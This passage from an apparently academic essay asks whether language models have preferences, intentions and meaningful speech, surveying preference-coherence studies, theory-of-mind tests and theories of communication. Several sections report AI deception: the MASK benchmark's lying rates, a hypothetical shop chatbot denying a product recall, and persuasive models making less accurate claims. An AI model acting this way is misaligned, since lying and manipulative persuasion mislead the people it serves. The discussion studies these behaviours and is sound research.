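Aims are harder to test by direct questions, so researchers have models choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which outcome they preferred by answering "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders, then looked for the scale of values, or *utility function*, that best fitted the choices. In their version, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

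P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If x is one unit better than y on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Circular preferences fit no such scale. For example, a model might choose the parrot over a kayak, the kayak over a holiday, and the holiday over the parrot. If a model chose by coin toss, a quarter of all triplets would be circular. Mazeika and colleagues found that fewer than 1 per cent of triplets were circular in the largest models. Larger models' choices, including choices between gambles, also fitted the utility function better. The researchers concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

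GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues say that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly. So a model's choices can be coherent with one another and still conflict with what it says it values.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. If someone really prefers A to B, she should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test models for this, they took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes, wrote three worse and three better variations on each, and had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 unrelated outcomes. A model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. If it picks the fourth version in 50 per cent of trials and the better fifth version in 48 per cent, it has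 failed.

Averaged across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of these seven-version series never went down. The share ranged from 10.1 per cent for a model without post-training to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so they could distinguish better versions from worse ones.

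The failure rate makes the choices look less consistent than they are, because a series fails if any one of its six steps goes down. If each step went the right way 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 61 per cent of the series would pass. Ajayi and colleagues report that the choices followed the order of the versions quite closely overall. Their results are compatible with a chooser that has real preferences and applies them unevenly.

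These results are a stronger objection to the claim that coherence grows with scale. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60 per cent, slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but GLM-4.5 did better without it.

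The failures also clustered by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89 per cent of the series about life and species but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about freedom and religion, and that the models may be faithfully reproducing the disagreement in their training data. Hofweber and colleagues found the same ambiguity in contradictory beliefs.

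### From preferences to work

A model that chooses "A" in a questionnaire doesn't have to act on that choice, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they had chosen. Here, too, the more capable models had fewer circular preferences. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was dull, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't like. The size of this effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

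Several models' choices depended heavily on which option came first. Wang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders. Both methods are reasonable for finding an underlying preference, but they hide a kind of incoherence. For example, a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between all the options.

Someone with an aim takes steps to achieve it, as well as choosing it when asked. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value means according to the ends they lead to. They used 20 sets of situations, in which a model might learn, for example, that one situation leads to a good outcome 70 per cent of the time and another only 20 per cent. If the good outcome is worth 10 and the bad one nothing, the situations should be worth 7 and 2. Larger models' preferences came closer to this pattern, and the effect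 disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. But the models only had to value the means correctly, not take them.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when a good piece would bring about an outcome they prefer. They first worked out how seven models ranked possible outcomes, and these rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of pieces without seeing the promises. For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt.

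| Prompt for the first piece | Prompt for the second piece | Judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the model ranked high | Reward it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | No reward | 40.5% |

The models could write better essays when urged to, and they wrote worse ones when winning would fund something harmful, so they took some account of the stakes. But they did not work harder for outcomes they preferred. If a model had intended to bring about its favourite outcome and believed that a better essay would help, not trying harder would clearly have been a failure to take the means to its end.

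More likely, the models never had that intention. Forced choices show what a system would pick, but a system intends something only if it has settled on getting it. For example, a guest who would choose tea over coffee if forced to may not be trying to get either. The experiment is therefore evidence against treating the rankings as a list of the models' aims, but it leaves open whether they have other aims, such as doing what the prompt asks.

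The rankings sometimes correlate with behaviour. Ren and colleagues found that models that placed more value on honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, also lied less often in their tests. The correlation was about −0.5 in the weaker of their two analyses. The preference may cause the models to lie less, but post-training for honesty could also have changed both the choices and the replies without either affecting the other.

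### What choices say about minds

Goldstein and Levinstein ask when such choices would show that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationists attribute these states together. On their view, a system wants whatever its actions promote, and believes whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Attributing these states is worthwhile only if many different actions serve the same goals.

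Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a system that only produces text can still have plenty of ways to act, since a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires. They cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. One version of ChatGPT offered more if it had previously been the player who could refuse. They take this to suggest that models can reason strategically about other agents, though the change in offer could also be an example of the instability that worries sceptics.

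Coding agents are a better case. They divide a job into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the error is in a certain file, wants to satisfy the user's request, and intends to follow its current plan, which it has often written out as a list.

Against this, Goldstein and Levinstein note that the agent's goals come from the user and that each session starts afresh. They also cite Millière's argument that post-training produces only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. If so, what looks like one set of desires may be a mix of tendencies from the training text, post-training and the current instructions. They think instability may be the most serious threat, because if a slightly different question gets a very different answer, it is hard to see both answers as means to a single goal.

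One reply they consider is that each session produces a separate agent with its own desires. This would also change what the preference experiments show, because those experiments presented each pair of options in a separate request. The choices would then come from thousands of agents that each chose once, so neither the circular preferences Mazeika and colleagues looked for nor the reversals Ajayi and colleagues found would make any of those agents incoherent. A test of a single agent would have to present the whole series in one conversation, where the agent could see its earlier answers and more easily stay consistent.

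Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says whatever serves it. Its contradictory answers would then be evidence that it lies, not that it has no beliefs. They offer this only as an idea worth developing. It needs some independent way of finding out what the model believes, because otherwise one can explain any answer by supposing that the speaker is lying.

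### Saying what one doesn't believe

MASK is an attempt at this. Each example includes a factual question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4). The model gets the neutral questions and also a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), some of these prompts have the model continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and others test whether it will stand by something false it has already said. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offered new evidence, since those might change the model's belief instead of giving it a reason to lie.

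Another model identified what each answer claimed, and a program compared the claims. An answer given under pressure counted as a lie if it contradicted the neutral answers, but not if it was evasive. A manual check of 150 examples agreed with the automatic result in 86.4 per cent of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Grok 2 in 63 per cent. Models trained with more computing power knew more of the facts but were, if anything, less honest. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so we cannot tell from these figures how often current models lie.

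A model that says one thing when asked neutrally and the opposite under pressure may be lying rather than incoherent. A liar breaks none of the four requirements, because she believes one thing, intends her hearer to believe another, and says what is needed to bring that about. A high rate of lying could therefore be evidence *for* communicative intentions, provided the false statements really are lies.

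MASK does not establish that models intend to mislead. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that conflicts with the speaker's belief and that the speaker makes to get someone to believe it. They test for the conflict but not for the intent, which they say is built into the examples. After GPT-4o replied, they asked it, without the pressure to lie, whether what it had said was true. Its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This shows that the model could still tell the false statements from the true ones, but any well-informed reader of the transcript could do the same without having had a part in writing it.

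Suppose a shop's chatbot, instructed to protect sales, assures a customer that a heater has never been recalled. When asked neutrally, it says the heater has been recalled. The false answer might be a chance result of sampling, which repeated trials would reveal. The instructions might have changed what the model treats as true. The model might be playing a salesman in a scene where the heater is safe. Or it might be trying to make the customer believe something false.

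To tell these apart, one could give the chatbot another task in the same conversation that depends on the facts, such as updating stock records that the customer never sees. If the instructions have changed what it treats as true, it should list the heater as fit for sale. If it is lying, it would mark the heater as recalled while still denying the recall to the customer. The customer could also mention that he is holding the recall notice. A chatbot that wants to deceive him would then have reason to believe that a flat denial will fail, and should try something else, such as claiming that the notice covers an older model. It would be adjusting its intention to fit a belief. A chatbot that was only reciting a salesman's lines might keep denying the recall.

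A good enough portrayal of a dishonest salesman would pass both tests, as a novelist's villain would. The model's written reasoning might help, but it can leave out what influenced the answer. It would be better to check the activations to see whether the network still represents the heater as recalled while it writes the denial. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that this is possible. Their measure of credence uses the model's answers, so it fails for any model that can lie, and they think it is unclear whether we can make sense of a model's beliefs apart from the text it produces. Goldstein and Levinstein report that some researchers claim to have found an internal distinction between truth and falsehood in language models, and that others, including Levinstein, think those studies are flawed. Even a reliable probe could show only that the network represents the heater as recalled, and we would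 still need the stock records and the customer's notice to find out whether the denial was meant for him.

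## Aiming at an audience: how much ordinary speech requires

A coding agent can have a stable, nested and coherent aim of repairing a file without trying to tell anybody anything. A shop's chatbot that tells a customer there is no recall so that he will believe his heater is safe would have a communicative intention, because it aims to get a response from him and relies on his seeing that it is telling him something. The tests of stability, hierarchy and coherence can't distinguish these two cases. Grice's clauses can, but they may require more than many human speakers can manage.

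### Thoughts about thoughts

Suppose you and a friend are looking for edible roots, and she points at the ground near your foot to tell you that there are tubers there. On a common reading of Grice, which the philosopher Richard Moore takes from the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, to understand her you would have to grasp that she *intends* you to *believe* that she *intends* you to *believe* that there are tubers. The inner pair of verbs corresponds to Grice's first clause and the outer pair to his second.

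That makes four layers of thought about thought. In one study that Moore cites, children of 10 and 11 kept track of three layers slightly better than chance and of four no better than chance. In another, six-year-olds could reason about what one person believes that another believes, but five-year-olds couldn't. Yet much younger children ask for things, refuse them and point them out to others. Sperber explains this by proposing that people are born with a special capacity for such thoughts. Moore objects that this just assumes evolution solved the problem at some point. Grice worried that his analysis described "too sophisticated a state to be found in a language-destitute creature".

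The clauses also seem to require the concept of belief, since a speaker who intends somebody to believe something apparently has to know what beliefs are, including that they can be false. Psychologists usually test for this with a story. Sally puts her sweets in a box and leaves, and while she is away somebody moves them to a basket. Children are then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. Young children typically say the basket, although Sally has no way of knowing the sweets are there. (Some tests that don't involve answering questions suggest that infants understand more than this.) If speaker meaning requires the concept of belief, a three-year-old who fails the test doesn't mean anything when she says that the milk is finished.

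### Catching someone's eye

Moore thinks a speaker can satisfy Grice's analysis with much simpler thoughts. He imagines an early human, before language, who finds tubers while a companion some way off is carrying the digging stick. She could walk over and take it, but that might start a fight. She could point at the ground, but that would achieve nothing if he wasn't looking. She could jump up and down until he looked, but he might not realise that she wanted something from him, or what it was. Her best plan is to catch his eye in a way that makes clear she wants something from *him*, and then point.

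In Moore's view, a woman who gets a man's attention and then points at the ground has done enough to communicate with him. Getting his attention first makes the pointing open, and so she intends him to recognise what she is trying to do. She has two plain intentions rather than one with several layers. She intends him to attend and respond to her gesture, and she intends him to look at the ground. Neither intention is about what he thinks she is thinking. She doesn't need the concept of a false belief either, because she can aim to change what he looks at. Orang-utans and bonobos do something like this when they point to show an experimenter where a tool is hidden.

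Moore claims only that such acts are sufficient for Gricean communication, not that people never have the more complicated thoughts. He also uses a revised analysis, which replaces Grice's third clause with a ban on deceiving the audience about one's intentions. A drawback of this change is that when Herod openly shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, he counts as meaning that John is dead, which Grice had wanted to deny.

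If Moore is right, the lack of four layers of thought doesn't rule out a language model as a speaker. But the model would still need an aim that concerns the hearer, and a chat window makes that aim hard to detect. When the woman in Moore's story catches her companion's eye, she shows that she knows she depends on his response. A chatbot's reply goes to whoever typed the last message, whatever is happening inside the network, so its delivery isn't evidence that the model has such an aim.

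An agent with several ways of reaching people is a better case. Suppose it needs someone to approve a payment and posts a request in a channel the whole office can read. If nobody answers, it might write to the accountant by name. That would resemble catching someone's eye, provided the agent did it because the first request had failed and not because it was instructed to send a reminder after ten minutes.

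### Commitments instead of intentions

The linguist and philosopher Bart Geurts moves further from Grice in *Communication as Commitment Sharing* (2019), which treats communication as taking on commitments to other people. If an adviser tells a walker that a mushroom is poisonous, she commits herself to him to act consistently with that claim. If she then eats it herself, he can demand an explanation. This commitment is a relation between the two of them, and she can have it without thinking anything in particular about what he thinks. It lets them coordinate because he can plan around what she said.

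This fits young children, who can learn what others will hold them to before they can reason about beliefs. It also fits speakers who commit themselves without meaning to, for example by nodding at a friend during an auction.

On Geurts's approach, whether a language model counts as a speaker depends on accountability rather than inner states. A chatbot that has called the mushroom poisonous can stick to that for the rest of the conversation, and the walker can complain if it then recommends a recipe for the mushroom. But commitments between people also work because someone who breaks them loses something, such as other people's trust. It isn't clear what a conversation instance could lose, since the walker can close the window and never meet it again. So the commitment account removes the need to look for nested thoughts, but it doesn't make it easy for a model to count as a speaker.

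### How far ahead people plan, and for whom

Human speakers start talking before they have prepared the whole sentence in detail. In 2000 the psychologists Zenzi Griffin and Kathryn Bock recorded the eye movements of people describing pictures of simple events. The speakers tended to look at each thing less than a second before they named it, which suggests that they were choosing words as they spoke.

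How far ahead people plan also depends on time pressure. In a 2002 study, Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets had volunteers do sums and say the answers aloud. Without a deadline, people took longer to start speaking when the sum was harder, but they didn't speak more slowly, so they had apparently finished the calculation first. Under a deadline, they started sooner and did part of the calculation while talking.

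Speakers don't always design what they say for the listener, either. In 1996, William Horton and Boaz Keysar had people describe a shape, such as a circle, that appeared next to a larger one. Sometimes the listener could see both circles, and sometimes only the speaker could see the larger one. Calling the circle "small" helps only a listener who can also see the larger one. Speakers who weren't rushed took this into account, but under time pressure they mentioned size about as often whether or not the listener could see the other circle. Horton and Keysar concluded that people first plan an utterance from their own point of view and then correct it for the listener if they have time. Other psychologists think speakers take listeners into account from the start, at least when the relevant information is simple.

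A model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the line is therefore more like us than it might seem. But these experiments concern the choice of words. The volunteers who were still adding up while they spoke had already decided to report the answer, and the speaker who needlessly said "small circle" was still trying to get her listener to find it. People often lack a detailed plan for the sentence and an accurate picture of the listener, but they still seem to have the aim of telling him something.

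### Attah's argument and the sceptic's reply

The philosopher Nuhu Osman Attah defends language models against the objection that they lack linguistic competence, however fluent they are, because they have no communicative intentions. He replies that this objection relies on strong Gricean assumptions about what linguistic competence involves, and that evidence about people has shown those assumptions to be false. If we drop them and compare how models and people work, he argues, we find no good reason to think that models lack communicative intentions. He concludes that such intentions can't distinguish human minds from language models.

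The argument works well against anyone who holds models to a standard that people don't meet. If a child can ask for milk without four layers of thought, we can't conclude that a model asks for nothing just because it lacks them. The argument works less well against the case that Millière and Buckner made in 2024, which relied on whether a speaker's aims persist and fit with her other aims. A four-year-old who wants milk usually meets both criteria, and she keeps asking until she gets it. So a critic could accept everything Moore says about children and still doubt that a model is trying to communicate anything.

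A sceptic can also answer that people have the capacity Grice described but don't always use it. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what a system can do, from *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. Tiredness or a deadline can impair performance without removing the competence. Horton and Keysar's speakers did adapt to their listeners when they had time. People can also usually say what they meant and correct a misunderstanding, even when they chose their words carelessly. If the walker takes "I would leave that one alone" to mean that the mushroom is too young to pick, the adviser can tell him that she meant it was poisonous.

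The distinction can also count in favor of models. Millière and Buckner point out that a model may fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability researchers want to measure, just as it may succeed without that ability. Chatbots also correct misunderstandings. If the walker misreads a chatbot's warning, the chatbot will probably explain that it was talking about poison.

But a good reader of the conversation could explain what the chatbot meant just as well, as with GPT-4o's verdicts on its own false statements. One could test this by giving the transcript to a different model and asking it what the chatbot meant. The chatbot's reply would have to be ambiguous enough for readers to disagree. If the chatbot's own account matched how its reply would go when continued repeatedly, and the other model's account didn't, this would be some evidence that the chatbot was drawing on more than the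 words. People might not do perfectly in a comparable test either, since the speech-exchange experiment suggests that they too work out what they have said partly by listening.

### Where will Sally look?

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to others. Researchers have given language models many of the tests psychologists use for it, and the philosopher Constant Bonard surveys the early results in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* At the end of 2023, most researchers denied that models had a theory of mind like ours, usually because the models did badly on stories like Sally's. A few reported that GPT-4's results were similar to people's.

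Much of the disagreement was about how to interpret success. Stories like Sally's are common in textbooks and on the internet, so a model can learn that the right answer is usually the place where the character left the object. The psychologist Tomer Ullman tested this in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In the original version of one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", so a character who hasn't looked inside should expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that the character would expect chocolate.

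Other critics have objected that answering a question about a belief is different from using the answer. Yuling Gu and colleagues (2024) wrote short stories for a set of tests called SimpleToM. In one, a shopper picks up a tin of crisps without knowing that they are mouldy. Models usually answered correctly that she didn't know, but they were much worse at predicting that she would therefore pay for the crisps and at judging whether her behaviour was reasonable.

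These models are now two or three years old, and newer ones may well handle transparent bags and mouldy crisps. The criticisms still apply to any test whose answers a model could learn from similar examples. Theory of mind is also only an ability, and a speaker can have it without having any aim to communicate. A detective, for example, has to work out what suspects believe even if she never speaks to them. And on Moore's account, a child can have a communicative intention before she can pass Sally's test.

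### Congratulations or criticism

Someone who shows you a birdhouse he has just built may want you to admire it or to tell him what is wrong with it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, asked whether models can tell which response the user wants, and whether they act on it. The study concerns the user's communicative purpose, not the model's, so it tests models as an audience.

Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, wrote pairs of messages about 60 objects. Both messages in a pair ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In the opening of one, the user said he was proud of what he had made, and in the opening of the other, he asked for blunt criticism. Kwon then trained a probe to tell the two purposes apart from the model's activations at the last token before its reply. To check that the probe wasn't just recognising particular phrases,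 he tested it on openings worded differently from those in its training data. The probe got essentially all of these right in six open models, while a program that used only the words did no better than chance.

The probe also identified the user's purpose in 87 to 95 per cent of cases where he never stated it, compared with 65 per cent for the program that looked only at words. For example, saying that a piece is a birthday present for his mother suggests that he hopes for appreciation, while saying that it is for his portfolio suggests that he wants scrutiny.

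Kwon tested separately whether the models acted on the purpose by counting how often they withheld feedback from users who only wanted recognition. He then steered the activations towards the state for "wants recognition" and counted again.

| Model | No unwanted feedback, by default | No unwanted feedback, with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
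| Qwen 2.5 14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three models contained information about what the user wanted, but it often made no difference to their replies. Telling Qwen 3B to consider what the person was looking for lowered its score from 65 to 45 per cent. An explicit instruction about the user's purpose worked about as well as steering.

Kwon's probe gives good evidence that the models carry this information. Millière and Buckner also require that a model use the information for it to count as a representation, and the evidence for that is more mixed. Steering worked only in layers later than the one where the probe first reached its best result, and only with a direction that Kwon had to search for. When he steered the two smaller Qwen models in the same way while users were asking for criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell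 from about 80 per cent to around 10, although a listener who understood the request would not have ignored it. Kwon argues that the direction wasn't merely a switch for feedback, because it was almost unrelated to the one that separated replies with feedback from replies without. With another pair of purposes, wanting sympathy and wanting help, steering did no better than random changes.

People also notice what somebody wants and fail to provide it. A colleague may see that you are proud of your birdhouse and still tell you that the roof is crooked. So the failures in Kwon's experiment don't show that the models can't respond to a user's purpose. The successes don't show that a model has a purpose of its own either, because information about what the user wants would be useful to a speaker who wished to please him, to one who wished to cheat him, and to a network that only predicts what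 a helpful assistant would write next. Kwon found the same information in two models that had not yet been post-trained, which fits Andreas's view that networks learn to represent the writer of a text in order to continue the text.

### Changing somebody's mind

Even if models regularly persuade people, they may not be trying to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to language models about political issues. The conversations changed people's opinions, and the models became considerably more persuasive when researchers trained them for it.

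In one of the methods, a model wrote at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn, and a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, picked the one with the largest predicted effect. The first model did not have to aim at anybody's beliefs for this to work, because the second could select a persuasive reply from candidates of varying quality. If there was an aim, it may have belonged to the researchers or to the system as a whole. Training a model directly on persuasive replies, by contrast, could give states inside the network something like Williams's directive function.

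Even among people, affecting an audience doesn't prove an intention to do so. A diary can convert a reader its author never imagined. People can also try to persuade an audience and fail, as when a campaigner knocks on doors all afternoon without changing a single vote.

Persuasion can also happen without the recognition that Grice required. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, and that these claims were less accurate when the models were more persuasive. A list of figures that changes a reader's mind might have done so even if he had found it on a bus, and in that respect it is like the photograph that Grice contrasted with a drawing.

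Ward's test could also help here. If a reader says at the start that he already agrees, a model that intends to change his mind should stop arguing or try to get him to act. A model that produces the same figures anyway may be very effective, but the reader's beliefs aren't guiding what it writes.

### Does a speaker have to care?

Grice held that conversation is normally cooperative, meaning that people adjust what they say to the purpose of the exchange. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models can't cooperate in this sense and therefore can't make assertions. In outline, Mahrad Almotahari's argument is this:

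1. A cooperative speaker must have *discursive respect*, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's conversational goal and to act accordingly.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To make an assertion, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
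6. So present language models can't make assertions.

Almotahari defends the second premise by considering what we would owe a model that had discursive respect for us. If you ask a stranger at a station whether he needs help and walk off when he starts to explain, you have treated him badly, because he was doing his part in a joint activity and you owed him yours. But if you close a browser tab while a chatbot is replying, you don't owe it an apology or an explanation. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no discursive respect for you, since otherwise you would have owed it respect in return. He compares people who feel they should be polite to chatbots with players who dislike hurting animals in a video game, although they know the animals aren't real.

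The inference works only if respect in a joint activity is enough to create the obligation. Almotahari suggests that we owe models nothing because they can't suffer the harm that disrespect does to people, such as making them feel small. Yet a system could give exactly the right weight to a user's goal without being able to feel small. It would then satisfy the definition in the first premise, and we might still be free to end the conversation. Almotahari would answer that a state which creates no obligation doesn't play the role of discursive respect. But then a speaker's ability to cooperate would depend on whether others can wrong it, which seems separate from what it is trying to do.

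His more direct argument starts from hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Developers train models to produce plausible text, he says, so training gives the models no concern for truth, and a speaker without that concern can't be trying to get things right for anyone. This fairly describes the first phase of training, but Hofweber and colleagues point out that post-training may reward accurate answers. To support the premise that models have no concern for truth, one would need to know how trained models behave when a false answer is easier to give than a true one.

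Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that models lack communicative intentions. Almotahari uses "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge, and he accepts that very young children can't make assertions in this sense because they aren't yet cooperative speakers. But a toddler who points at the window and says "dog" still wants you to look. Liars aren't cooperative either, but they intend their hearers to believe them.

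### Bonard's proposal

Bonard wants a way to decide whether AI and humans can genuinely communicate without relying on our impressions. He begins with ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a psychotherapist. It looked for words such as "mother" and answered with stock phrases like "Tell me more about your family". Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Anyone who reads ELIZA's 200 lines of code can see how it works. Nobody can read a large neural network in this way, and its training objective doesn't settle whether it can communicate. A network trained only to complete text might, for all we know, have acquired the intermediate goal of working out what writers mean, because this makes their text easier to complete.

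Bonard therefore proposes to treat models as psychologists treat people, whose brains we don't fully understand either. His method has three steps.

1. Use the best theory of human communication to say which mental capacities it requires.
2. Find or design experiments that test behaviour for those capacities.
3. Give the tests to an AI, with whatever changes are needed.

If the AI does as well as people, that is evidence it can genuinely communicate with us. Bonard calls communication genuine when people openly show their intention to communicate and others recognise it. In his version of Grice's handkerchief case, a man communicates by looking the detective in the eye and theatrically throwing the suspect's handkerchief on the floor at the crime scene.

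A model can pass a test by using a shortcut. BERT, an early language model, did about as well as people on a standard test of language understanding, but did very badly when researchers changed the wording slightly. It had relied on keywords that happened to appear with the right answers. Bonard recommends tests that differ systematically from the training data, but he admits that this doesn't solve the deeper problem of inferring capacities from behaviour. Block's machine, which takes its replies from a huge table, would pass any test of conversation. Bonard answers that his method can include finer-grained tests of what happens between the question and the reply, and he counts the activity of brains and artificial networks as behaviour for this purpose. On that definition, Kwon's probes and steering would belong to the method, though they test only how a model interprets a message.

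Some communication may also require consciousness, which behaviour might never reveal. A grieving person may want a friend to understand how the grief feels, and perhaps only someone capable of feeling can do that. Bonard replies that most theories of communication don't require this, and that an AI could genuinely communicate about other things. For example, warning someone that a mushroom is poisonous doesn't seem to require knowing what being poisoned feels like.

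The first step is harder than Bonard's outline makes it look, because the result depends on which theory the testers choose. Testers who follow Sperber will ask the model to keep track of what one person intends another to believe about a third, while those who follow Moore will leave its request unanswered and see whether it tries to get somebody's attention. A model might do well on the first test and badly on the second, and most three-year-olds would do the reverse.

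## What model outputs mean if no intention lies behind them

A model that failed every test of communication that Bonard or anyone else devised would still write what looks like ordinary English. Millière and Buckner (2024) give the example "She left the company in a strong position". If nobody intended anything by that sentence, is there a fact about what it means?

### One sentence, two readings

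The sentence can mean that the company was doing well when she left, or that she was, because "in a strong position" can describe either. If a journalist writes it about a departing chief executive, readers may have to guess which meaning was intended. Their guess will be right or wrong because the journalist had one of the two in mind, and they could ask the journalist which it was.

If a model writes the sentence without any intention, nothing corresponds to what the journalist had in mind, so Millière and Buckner doubt that the sentence has one definite meaning. The words still have both of their English meanings, but there is no speaker meaning to determine which one applies.

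The surrounding text will often favour one reading, but this only shows which reading is more useful. If the model has just written that profits doubled and adds that her successor inherited no debts, a sensible reader will take the company to be the strong one. A journalist could still have written the same paragraph and meant the other reading. In a two-line biography, the context might favour neither.

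Two philosophers in Sweden think it is too generous to conclude from this that model outputs have ordinary meanings but are sometimes ambiguous.

### From "bat" to every word

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's sentences have even a literal meaning, which Millière and Buckner had thought hardly controversial. Their argument goes roughly like this:

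1. The same words can express different things on different occasions, and the speaker's intention determines which.
2. This holds for all words, because any string of letters could have belonged to a different language with different conventions.
3. So words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs.
4. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
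5. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that the thing in the window is a piece of sports equipment. Her hearers naturally take her to mean the equipment, and on that interpretation what she said is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she still said something false. If so, her intention apparently determines what "bat" means here, and the most sensible interpretation doesn't.

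Pronouns and words like "tall" raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them. Most readers will think of Maya, but if Sita can't recognise anyone at that distance without her glasses, Sita is the more natural choice. "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, is true if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that if a model wrote these sentences without the relevant intentions, there would be no fact about which woman was said to be wearing the glasses or whom Malik was being compared with.

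Critics could reply that many sentences contain no such words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that marks on a page have meaning only because people give it to them by convention, and conventions differ. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, so a speaker has to be following one set of conventions rather than another. She can't choose freely, however, because in Toronto she couldn't expect anyone to think of a car.

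The argument depends on this generalisation. Without it, the examples show only that some outputs are ambiguous, and ambiguous sentences still have meaning. "A bat is stuck in the window" has more than one English reading, but none is about trains, whoever or whatever wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument therefore requires that only an intention can make a text English.

They explain the impression of meaning with an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like a sentence. A passer-by can read the trail by pretending that somebody wrote it. They call the meaning she finds *ersatz*, and they think we read chatbots in the same way. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer,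 and we think of the animal because that makes the answer relevant and likely to teach us something.

### The vector for "bat"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require Sita to think about conventions when she speaks. An intention can be *implicit*, which means roughly that one of the speaker's concepts explains what she says. A small child could meet this standard. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and if the animal concept leads her to say "bat", she is talking about the animal.

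They think models can't have communicative intentions. Tokenisers split words without regard to meaning. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so they doubt that a language model can register that its tokens stand for words. If it intends anything, they think, it intends to predict tokens. They also argue that when Sita explains how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she may choose among several wordings, but all of them give the same directions, whereas random sampling can lead a model to incompatible answers.

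They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. This is true only of the input, because attention later adapts each vector to the surrounding text, as Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how training could separate the two senses of "racket". The network has to predict words like "tennis" and "serve" near some occurrences and words like "din" and "banging" near others, which pushes the vectors for the two uses apart. Stone and Stojnić cite studies that found such differences between word senses in trained models.

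A model's internal state when it writes "bat" may well depend on which kind of bat the text is about. In the carrot couplet, a state for "rabbit" was active before the word appeared and influenced the line. Such states seem to have much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention.

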